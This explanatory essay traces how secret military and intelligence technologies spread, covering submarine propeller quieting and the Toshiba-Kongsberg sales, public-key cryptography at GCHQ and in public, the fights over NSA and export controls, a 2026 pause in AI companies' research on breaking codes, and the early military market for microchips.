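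Later designers covered hulls with sound-absorbing tiles, built reactors that could run at low power without their main pumps, and changed the propeller. A larger propeller can turn more slowly for the same thrust, which delays cavitation. If its blades curve backwards like a scimitar, different parts of each blade meet the slow water at different moments, which weakens the jolt. These blades have complicated surfaces, and any roughness or error in their shape can bring the noise back.

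These measures work best together, because the loudest source hides the others. If the machinery emits 90 units of sound power and the propeller 10, a perfectly silent propeller would cut the total from 100 to 90, and the detection range by only 5 percent. If the machinery noise had already been reduced to 1 unit, the same propeller would cut the total from 11 to 1, and the range by 70 percent. Real sonar picks out individual tones rather than adding up all the sound, but a better propeller still helps much more on a submarine with quiet machinery.

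### One navy and two chosen allies

The US Navy was the only American customer for nuclear submarines, and from the mid-1970s only two shipyards built them, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia. No civilian ship needs the combination of a silent reactor, a rafted engine room and a scimitar-bladed propeller. The government paid for the development, and the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules covered the reactors.

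Some foreign customers were interested. In 1987 Canada announced plans for 10 to 12 nuclear submarines and considered British and French designs, but it dropped the plan two years later, largely because of the cost. American shipbuilders also wanted to build diesel submarines for foreign navies. The US Navy resisted, partly because it feared that its submarine technology would leak.

The US government did share its nuclear propulsion technology with Britain. On 3 July 1958, a day after Congress had relaxed the Atomic Energy Act for close allies, the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement. It allowed them to exchange nuclear weapons information and authorised the sale to Britain of one complete submarine propulsion plant, with fuel for ten years. Westinghouse supplied the plant, and the Royal Navy put it in its first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in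 1963. HMS *Valiant* followed in 1966 with a reactor built in Britain. With official help and an experienced industry, Britain had gone from operating a submarine with an American plant to operating one with its own in about three years. The agreement also restricted what Britain could pass on, so Canada would have needed American consent to buy the British design.

The second ally is Australia, which in September 2021 announced AUKUS with Britain and the United States, a partnership to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. According to the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, the plan the three governments published in 2023 was for Australia to receive two used American Virginia-class submarines, in 2032 and 2035, and reportedly at least one new one in 2038. On 30 May 2026 the governments endorsed a change to three used submarines, which the US Department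 of War said would simplify supplies and maintenance. Australia and Britain will also build a new class together, SSN-AUKUS.

The AUKUS submarine programme was going ahead in late 2026. The South China Morning Post (2026), in *Australia ramps up Aukus funding*, put the total cost to Australia at up to $250 billion over 30 years. Four American submarines are due to start operating from a base near Perth in 2027, and in October the Pentagon named the USS *Colorado* as the first (Ceder, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*, 2026). Two days later Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the country was on track to get its own submarines in the early 2030s (The Jakarta Post, *AUKUS on track for Australia subs in early 2030s, Marles says*, 2026).

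Australia will get less know-how than Britain did. Its reactors will arrive as sealed units that need no refuelling, and it has agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for them. The main obstacle to the American sales is now a shortage of submarines, because the two yards have been delivering fewer than the US Navy wants. American law requires the president to certify before a transfer that it will not weaken the US fleet. Each sale of a used submarine leaves the US Navy with one fewer and does not lengthen the production run, although Australia is paying about $3 billion to expand American production.

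### What the Walker ring told Moscow

The Soviet Union did not put machinery on rafts until the Victor III class, which entered service in 1978, about 18 years after the launch of the *Thresher*. American officers had expected quieter Soviet submarines much sooner and were surprised at how loud new ones still were in 1976. This delay fits the idea that technology spreads slowly when nobody is allowed to sell it. But the Soviet navy may also have put speed, diving depth and numbers first because it did not know how easily the Americans could hear its submarines.

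John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1967 and later recruited his brother, his son and a friend. He supplied settings for the navy's cipher machines, which let the Soviets read secret messages. According to Wrubel, these included traffic about submarine tactics, and Moscow learned from them that the Americans could track its submarines by their propeller noise. The FBI arrested Walker in 1985, and he pleaded guilty.

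The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* reports that some naval circles called the Victor III the "Walker" class because they assumed that Walker's information had led to its quieter design. The dates are consistent with this but don't prove it. Learning from Walker that its submarines were too loud could give the Soviet navy a reason to invest in quieting, but it still needed the means to make better propellers, and it turned to Western companies for these.

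### The machine tool sales

To prevent such purchases, the United States and its allies had since 1950 used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on which exports to withhold from communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty, had about a dozen staff and left enforcement to its members. According to Wrubel, Norway had six export licensing officials, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488.

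In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which was about half owned by the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine offered the MBP-110, a nine-axis milling machine for ship propellers. Each axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn independently, and having nine let it follow the curved surface of a blade and reach between overlapping blades. CoCom banned sales to the Soviet Union of machine tools with three or more axes.

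The parties signed five contracts in 1981. One covered four milling machines, with spare parts and service for five years, and went through C. Itoh, a large trading house that usually handled Toshiba Machine's exports. Under two others, Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the machines, and Toshiba Machine was to install the computers before shipment. The last two gave Wako Koeki a finder's fee. Two years later the Soviets ordered four smaller machines.

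King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) lists what the companies sold and what they told the authorities:

| Date | Equipment | Price | Declared as | In place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Four MBP-110 nine-axis machines, each weighing over 220 tonnes, for propellers up to 30 feet (9 metres) across | $17.4 million | Simpler TDP 70/110 machines for a civilian facility in Leningrad | Two by December 1983, the others later |
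| 1981 | Kongsberg NC-2000 controllers, with software for designing and making propellers | Not listed | Controllers for less advanced machines; "spare parts" | With the nine-axis machines |
| April 1983 | Four five-axis propeller milling machines | $10.7 million | Drilling machines | By late 1984 |

Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the first machines had only two axes, and nobody at the ministry questioned this. The ministry's role is disputed. Wrubel cites a Japanese newspaper report of a memo in which a ministry official explained how the company could get around the rules.

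The Soviets bought training as well as equipment. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips over 18 months to install the nine-axis machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them and consult the company's experts. Such contact can pass on some of the tacit knowledge that drawings leave out.

Toshiba Machine was willing to sell, but Japanese law forbade the sale. The ban failed because the company lied and officials did not check its claims. Unlike the government in the export model, Japan and Norway were deciding whether to allow a sale that would mainly harm another country's navy, that of the United States. Japan and Western European countries traded more with the Soviet bloc than the United States did, and had long argued for narrower export controls.

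### Discovery and penalties

Accounts differ on how the sales were discovered. Japanese officials said that Kazuo Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office, wrote to CoCom about them in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from several clues. The public learned of the sales in 1987.

Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London puts the cost at more than $100 million, over three times the price of all eight machines. C. Itoh could not export machine tools to those countries for three months. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned, as did the president of Toshiba Machine. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two of its executives suspended prison sentences.

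Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information to the licensing authorities. The parent company survived. It was developing Penguin missiles for the US Navy, so the Americans had some interest in keeping it in business.

The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba products for two to five years. Hajime Tamura, Japan's trade minister, flew to Washington to calm Congress and called the sale an "unforgivable criminal act", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Sale ‘Criminal,’ Japanese Says* (1987). A paper later declassified by the CIA argued that mandatory sanctions would make other countries less willing to cooperate on export controls. In 1988 Congress settled on a narrower law that, for three years, banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and barred their parent companies from US government contracts.

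Both exporting countries also tightened their controls. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three to five years and planned to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway proposed to extend the time limit for prosecuting such violations from two years to ten.

### How much the machines mattered

The highest damage estimates came from Washington. An unnamed Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor (*Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*) about a secret assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency and Naval Intelligence. The agencies concluded that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that countering this would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years. That is about a thousand times what the Soviets paid for the eight machines. Other estimates ranged from $1 billion to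 $100 billion.

Senator Jesse Helms said that the range at which NATO could hear Soviet submarines had fallen from 200 miles to 10. If detection range varies with the square root of sound power, that drop would require a 400-fold cut in sound power. New propellers alone could achieve this only if the old ones had produced more than 99 percent of the noise, or at least 95 percent if sound spread only horizontally. Soviet engineers had also quieted the machinery, so the new propellers cannot account for the whole reduction.

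The timing also casts doubt on the official view. Hideo Aoki, a Japanese defence commentator, pointed out that Soviet submarines began getting quieter around 1980, before the first machines arrived. Kumagai, who had worked as an interpreter for Toshiba Machine's technicians, said that the machines were not fully tested until autumn 1984. By then the Soviets had launched the first submarines of the quieter Sierra and Akula classes. Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, therefore thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had helped to quiet them. He credited Soviet work on machinery mountings, pumps and the flow of water around the hull.

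Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew for certain where all the machines had gone. Two were in Leningrad's Baltic Shipyard, which, according to Kumagai, built only surface ships. He believed the other two were at the nearby United Admiralty Shipyard, which had built Victor-class submarines. He recalled that Soviet technicians watched the installation at the Baltic yard by day, repeated the work elsewhere at night and came back exhausted in the morning. Some American officials later concluded that the Soviets used the five-axis machines for submarine propellers and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers.

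Polmar's argument about timing has a weakness, because a shipyard can replace a propeller long after launching the submarine. Propellers also appear to have been the next problem the Soviets needed to solve. In 1984 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, told Congress that his forces could still find the Victor III by listening at low frequencies, including those of its propeller blades. This suggests that the rafts had worked and left the propeller as one of the loudest remaining sources. Better propellers would have been much more useful to the Soviet navy then than ten years earlier. Polmar himself expected the machines to produce high-quality propellers faster and more cheaply, and possibly quieter ones.

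The Soviets might have built quiet submarines without Toshiba Machine's tools. The United States had done so in the 1960s, before such tools existed, although finishing complicated propeller blades by hand is slow. Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had similar French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The company had an obvious reason to say so, but a Norwegian police inquiry in 1987 also found that Kongsberg had supplied controllers for machine tools that firms in several other Western countries sold to the Soviet Union.

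The sale probably helped the Soviet navy to make good propellers in quantity, and so made its later submarines quieter. It cannot explain the quietness of the Victor III. If the estimate of $25 billion to $30 billion covers the whole cost of countering quieter submarines, it is therefore too high. The damage from the sale is only the added cost of facing those submarines earlier, or in larger numbers, than would have happened without the sale, and nobody has published a convincing estimate of that.

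Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, developed the MBP-110 for shipbuilders worldwide, and the US government did not fund, own, license or buy it. Like the European firms that sold centrifuge parts to Pakistan, the company could help a foreign government make a weapon without having the weapon's designs. The US Navy's position as the single buyer kept American nuclear submarines off the open market, but not the tools used to make their propellers.

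## Public-key cryptography: invented in secret and again in public

Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it inside government. American academics rediscovered it a few years later and published it. Because the same idea started in both settings, the case is close to a natural experiment. The comparison is imperfect because GCHQ was an agency rather than a contractor, and the American academics worked at universities rather than for a firm with many customers.

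### How public-key encryption works

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely. If every pair in a group of *n* people needs its own key, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for 1,000 people.

In public-key encryption, each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. A thousand people need only a thousand pairs of keys, and nobody has to deliver a secret key to anyone else.

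The best-known method, RSA, relies on multiplication being easier than factoring. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but mathematicians have long believed that recovering the primes from the product is very hard. Small numbers are enough to show the method:

1. The receiver chooses the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get *n* = 33. She also works out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
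2. She chooses *e* = 3 and looks for a number *d* such that *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The answer is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21.
3. She publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret.
4. To send her the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
5. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, which gives 27,512,614,111, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

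For a message *m* and its encrypted form *c*, the two steps are

*c* = *m*^*e* mod *n* and *m* = *c*^*d* mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Together they raise the message to the power 21, and for any number below 33 this gives back the same number. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the private key just as the receiver did. A typical modern key therefore uses a product of more than 600 digits.

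The keys also work in the opposite order. If the owner applies her private key to a message, the result is a digital signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the message came from her.

### GCHQ's "non-secret encryption"

In the late 1960s the British armed forces expected to use many more radios, and James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, was looking for a cheaper way to supply them with encryption keys. He had read an American report from the Second World War about a telephone line on which the receiver adds noise to hide the conversation and then subtracts it. As Bruce Schneier explains in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the receiver does all the encryption and the sender needs no key. The American government had classified the idea.

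According to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*, Ellis wrote two papers in 1970, one on digital messages and one on analogue ones, and GCHQ's director released them decades later. The digital paper proved that "non-secret encryption" was possible, but its method needed impractically large tables of numbers. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a practical method in 1973, essentially RSA with *n* as the public exponent *e*. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another, very similar to the one Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman later published.

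GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), about the discovery but made little use of it. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and GCHQ already had a working system for delivering keys. It did not apply for a patent, which would have meant publishing the method. Williamson later said that he had urged his superiors to block the Americans' patent and that they had declined.

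Ellis described GCHQ's attitude in an internal history in 1987. Most scientists want to publish first, he wrote, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little about it as possible. This explains GCHQ's silence before 1976 better than its silence over the next two decades, when the method was already public and publication could have revealed only what the agency had known and when. But the agency had no customers to win by publishing, and secrecy was its normal practice.

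In December 1997, when a new Labour government was promoting openness, GCHQ began putting online six papers from 1970 to 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Ellis had died a few weeks earlier. The evidence for the secret invention comes from GCHQ, which wanted credit for it, and the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson questioned the agency's claims. However, Schneier reported that experts believed the claims, and Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the same discovery in parallel.

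### The public invention

Diffie and Hellman, who worked together at Stanford University, published *New Directions in Cryptography* in November 1976. It showed how two people can agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose they publicly choose the prime 11 and the base 2. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴ = 16 divided by 11, which is 5. The first then calculates 5³ and the second 8⁴, and both divide by 11 and get a remainder of 4, which is their key. With large enough numbers, an eavesdropper who sees only the public numbers and the messages should not be able to work out the key.

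They also proposed full public-key encryption and digital signatures, though they had no practical method for either. They were thinking of businesses, which would need a way to sign contracts if electronic ones replaced paper. The GCHQ mathematicians were looking for a way to send military secrets, and their papers do not include digital signatures. The prospect of civilian users therefore seems to have led to a broader invention.

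Within a few months of the paper's publication, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had read it and found RSA. Ellis's idea had gone nearly four years without a practical method. Cocks reportedly found one in an evening once a colleague had described the problem to him. Much of that delay therefore came from how few people knew about the problem.

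*Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and thousands of readers wrote to MIT for the technical paper. Stanford and MIT obtained American patents in 1980 and 1983, but the inventors had already published, which ruled out patents in most other countries. Foreign programmers could therefore use RSA free of charge, while American companies needed a licence until September 2000. The three MIT inventors founded RSA Data Security in 1982 to sell the technology, and the company enforced its patent rights against unlicensed users in the United States.

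Demand for public-key methods grew slowly. Banks had needed encryption since the early 1970s, but they wanted the kind in which both ends share a secret key. According to Konheim, a former IBM cryptographer, IBM protected Lloyds Bank's cash machines with a cipher based on the work of his colleague Horst Feistel. A bank controls both the cash machine and the computer it connects to, so it can install the same key in both. An online shop, however, cannot deliver secret keys in advance to customers it has never met. Public-key cryptography gained a mass market once people began to buy things on the web.

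The table compares progress inside government with progress in public. The first column includes the STU-III, a secure telephone that the NSA introduced for officials and contractors.

| Step | Inside government | In public |
|---|---|---|
| General idea | 1970 | 1975–76 |
| Practical method | 1973–74 | 1976–77 |
| Publication | 1997 | 1976–78 |
| First large-scale product | STU-III telephone, 1987 | Lotus Notes office software, 1989 |
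| Use by the general public | None | Web browsers, from about 1995 |

Public-key cryptography took about 17 years to reach large-scale use inside government and 13 or 14 in public. Having many potential customers saved only a few years at first, probably because everyone had to wait for cheaper computers. Access differed much more than timing. The NSA supplied hundreds of thousands of telephones to chosen users, while anyone could download a browser. The telephone's designers could also read the published papers, so nobody knows whether the secret research alone would have led to the telephone. Diffie recalled Ellis telling him when they met in 1982 that the Americans had done far more with the idea than GCHQ had.

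### The NSA's attempts to stop publication

The NSA feared that public research would make foreign communications harder to read. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was organising a symposium on cryptography. Meyer warned that presenting research there might break the arms export rules, which covered cryptography. Corrigan-Gibbs, in *Keeping Secrets*, describes how Hellman and his students had to ask whether publishing their research could be a crime.

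Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyers, and the symposium went ahead. Faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that the universities would support the speakers if they were prosecuted, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

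In 1978 the NSA acted officially, obtaining secrecy orders on two patent applications. A university foundation had filed one of them, for an encryption device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The foundation's lawyer wrote that July that the usual way to challenge an order was to argue that too much was already public for it to serve a purpose (Bremer, 1978, *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*). The foundation did not need to make that argument, because the university administration's efforts apparently got the order lifted.

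The other application came from Carl Nicolai, who had invented a speech scrambler with some partners and hoped to sell it cheaply to radio users. According to the NSA's own history, quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the agency's research directorate nor its directorate for secure communications wanted to classify the device. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, thought it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) reports that Inman nevertheless decided to "err on the side of national security". Nicolai protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months.

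Both orders failed much faster than the wartime ones, some of which had lasted five years. The country was at peace, and the inventors could complain to newspapers and Congress. The Justice Department also advised in 1978 that requiring a licence under the export rules to publish cryptographic research would be unconstitutional. In 1981 a group of academics and officials agreed that researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication and would be free to ignore its advice.

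Public money did not give the government control over this research. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, had supported work by both groups of inventors without restricting what they published. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund part of Adleman's work, but he refused because he feared that the agency would then decide what he could publish.

### The export dispute of the 1990s

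By the 1990s researchers could publish freely, but companies still needed a licence to export strong encryption, which American law classed as a munition. Officials usually approved mass-market software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits (0s or 1s). Netscape therefore made one browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used more than a hundred computers to find one of Netscape's export keys in eight days. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many values, so the same computers could never have searched them all.

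The companies were willing to sell strong encryption, but the government forbade it. The government had not paid to develop these products, so it would gain almost nothing from a sale and could lose a good deal of intelligence. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly while government agencies held copies of the keys, but few customers wanted it.

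Software and telephone companies lobbied for looser rules, arguing that foreign rivals would take their customers. A team at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers. As in the nuclear market, refusing to export protects little if the buyer can find another supplier. By 1999, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports.

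Others fought the rules without expecting to profit. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP that gave ordinary people strong public-key encryption, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan into a computer.

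The government's distinction between books and software also led to court cases. Philip Karn, an engineer, got permission to export a textbook on cryptography but not a disk containing the same code. He sued and lost. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program online. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech, which the constitution protects, and in May 1999 an appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one. The court later withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed with Peter Junger, a law professor, that the constitution protects source code.

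The government had already relaxed its export controls by then. It had moved most encryption from the arms export list to the Commerce Department's rules in 1996 and gradually allowed longer keys. In September 1999 the White House announced that companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. The new rules took effect in January 2000 and also let people post source code online if they notified the government.

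The old controls had delayed strong encryption abroad, especially for people who used the encryption that came with their browser. They also left weaknesses behind. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short export-grade keys, and that an attacker could make modern browsers use them.

### Commercial pressure and academic freedom

Academic freedom was the more important force in the 1970s. No company was selling public-key cryptography when Diffie and Hellman published it or when the IEEE held its symposium. Universities defended their researchers, and the constitution made them difficult to stop. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the NSA as responding to several major advances by academics. Nicolai had a commercial motive, but his secrecy order was lifted partly because so much was already public.

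Commercial pressure probably mattered more in the 1990s. The courts had not settled the constitutional question when the White House changed its policy, and a final victory for Bernstein might have freed source code without freeing finished products. The concession on retail products met the companies' main demand, and Congress might have passed the bill if the White House had not acted. The permission to post source code owed more to the lawsuits. But without the earlier publications, foreign companies would have had fewer products to offer, and American ones would have lost their best argument.

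The NSA eventually honoured Diffie too. The agency's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* quotes a nomination for its Hall of Honor that credits him with founding a new field of scientific inquiry.

### The NSA's request to AI companies in 2026

In late 2026 the NSA was again trying to slow research outside government, this time on breaking codes rather than making them. AI companies had at first published such work. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to improve at codebreaking, because new standards were still being tested.

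Later discoveries did affect systems in use. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics from RSA and should withstand quantum computers. The agency did not say what the weaknesses were. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common public-key method, was at risk. However, the government saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

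*The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. The companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

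The next day, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this research at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to demand a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had agreed to pause.

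Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, VandeHei reports. Restraint would leave no finished attacks to steal, and the delay would give organisations time to replace vulnerable systems. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, points out that spies could steal the AI models themselves and use them to find the attacks. He supports letting the government decide, though he expects a pause to gain only a few months to a year or two. Meanwhile, defenders would not know which systems were about to fail.

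Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose dangerous findings, but objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. GCHQ's experience supports that doubt, since its secret appears to have held and outsiders still found the same idea within six years. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because her company sells encryption products.

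Six years would be ample time to replace vulnerable systems, but the companies' lead over their rivals may be much shorter. Geo News reports that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, while Mowshowitz expects China to need about a year to make the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. If Mowshowitz is right, a pause could protect organisations that move as quickly as Anthropic and OpenAI, but with a gap of only 90 days, Chinese researchers could find the weaknesses before even these two companies have finished.

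The companies have resisted much less than software makers did in the 1990s. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how this research proceeds and who sees the results. Even so, the joint statement cites Goldwasser's argument against slowing the research, and Geo News reports frustration among researchers. Export controls threatened Netscape's sales because its foreign customers wanted strong encryption, whereas an AI company can sell its models without selling attacks on encryption. A clearance requirement could hurt the companies more, because they employ many foreign experts, some of whom might lose access to their own work.

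## Microchips: from a military market to a commercial one

The companies that made the first integrated circuits had almost no civilian customers, unlike American browser makers, which already had many when they asked to export strong encryption. In 1962 US government agencies bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms sold, but by 1968 civilian customers were buying most of them.

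A transistor is a small electronic switch or amplifier made from a semiconductor such as silicon. An integrated circuit, or microchip, combines several transistors and other components in one piece of semiconductor, which saves weight and removes many of the connections that tended to fail. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958. A year later Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian company, designed a version suited to mass production.

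### The government as first customer

Private buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided against using them in its new 360 computers (Slomovic 1988, *Anteing Up*). Two government decisions brought the chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use them in the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them to guide its Minuteman II missile.

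The Computer History Museum's *1962* puts Apollo's purchases at 200,000 chips costing $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in all. By 1965, the Minuteman missile program had become the largest buyer. According to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965), its contractor bought $16 million worth of chips that year, about a fifth of the industry's sales.

The figures in this table come from the economist John Tilton, who published them in 1971. "Government" includes NASA and several civilian agencies as well as the armed forces.

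| Year | Total sales of integrated circuits | Government purchases | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $3.32 |
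| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $2.33 |

Other counts give the government a smaller share. An *Electronics World* survey of manufacturers put the military share at about 65 percent in 1964, and a table in Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) puts the government share at 55 percent in 1965. But the counts all show the share falling quickly. Government purchases rose more than sevenfold between 1963 and 1968, but their share fell because civilian sales grew much faster.

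### How early orders lowered the price

A factory makes many identical chips on one thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and throws away those that don't work. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many chips work, so the cost of each good chip depends heavily on the yield, the share that pass testing. Suppose a wafer costs $200 to process and holds 200 chips. If 10 percent work, each good chip costs $10. If experience raises the yield to 50 percent, each costs $2.

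Tilton estimated that production costs for early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time a company's total output to date doubled. If *d* is the fall per doubling, the cost after *k* doublings is

*c* = *c*₀ × (1 − *d*)^*k*

where *c*₀ is the starting cost. Prices for the whole industry followed a similar path. Dividing sales by average price gives about 80,000 chips in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. Total output to date doubled between 11 and 12 times over those years, while the average price fell from $50 to $2.33, or about 23 percent per doubling. This is only a rough check, because it ignores chips made before 1962 and changes in the kinds of chip that companies sold.

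The government paid for the first doublings, when chips were too expensive for most other customers. It also reduced suppliers' risk by paying them while work was still in progress, and gave them detailed feedback on their chips' performance.

Companies were looking for civilian buyers well before military orders levelled off. In May 1964 Fairchild cut the price of some chips from $25 to $5, as Electronics' *Integrated Circuit* (1964) reported, and rivals accused it of dumping chips that had failed government specifications. By late 1965 Fairchild sold a simple logic chip for 99 cents. Electronics World estimated that the same circuit would cost about $6 to assemble from separate parts. At these prices the chips appealed to buyers who did not care about weight. RCA bought them for a computer, and hearing aids were the main consumer product to use them.

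Military orders had helped silicon transistors in the same way. Germanium was easier to work with, but the armed forces needed devices that could withstand a wider range of temperatures and paid extra for silicon. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) report in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* that the average price of a silicon transistor fell from $17.81 in 1957 to $0.86 in 1965. They think that without military revenue, American firms would probably have developed the technology at a similar pace to European and Japanese firms. A dominant buyer may therefore have made chips spread sooner than a purely commercial market would have.

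### Why the chips did not stay military

The early chip makers resembled both firms in the export model. They depended on one customer, as a defence contractor does, but they had invested their own money, as a commercial firm does, and needed to sell to other customers to recover it.

The Army, Navy and Air Force each funded different ways of shrinking circuits in the 1950s, but none produced the integrated circuit. Kilby worked without government money, though he knew the military was interested. In 1959 semiconductor companies spent $54.0 million of their own money on research, and the government contributed $16.2 million. Fairchild largely avoided military research contracts, so it owned its inventions and could sell them to civilian customers.

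The government could still have restricted privately funded inventions, as it had done with wartime secrecy orders. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, worried about this after its scientists invented the transistor in 1947. According to Slomovic, Bell Labs had paid for the research itself, so it was able to wait until a week before the public announcement to tell the military about the device. Mowery adds that the transistor was demonstrated privately to officers in June 1948 partly to find out whether they would insist on classifying it, but they did not.

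AT&T then spread the technology deliberately. In 1951 it invited 301 people from industry, the armed forces and universities to a symposium on the transistor, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. The next year it taught production methods to companies that had paid a $25,000 licence fee. An AT&T vice president later explained that "we couldn't keep it to ourselves and we couldn't make all the technical contributions". The company expected to gain more from other people's improvements to telephone equipment than from keeping the transistor to itself.

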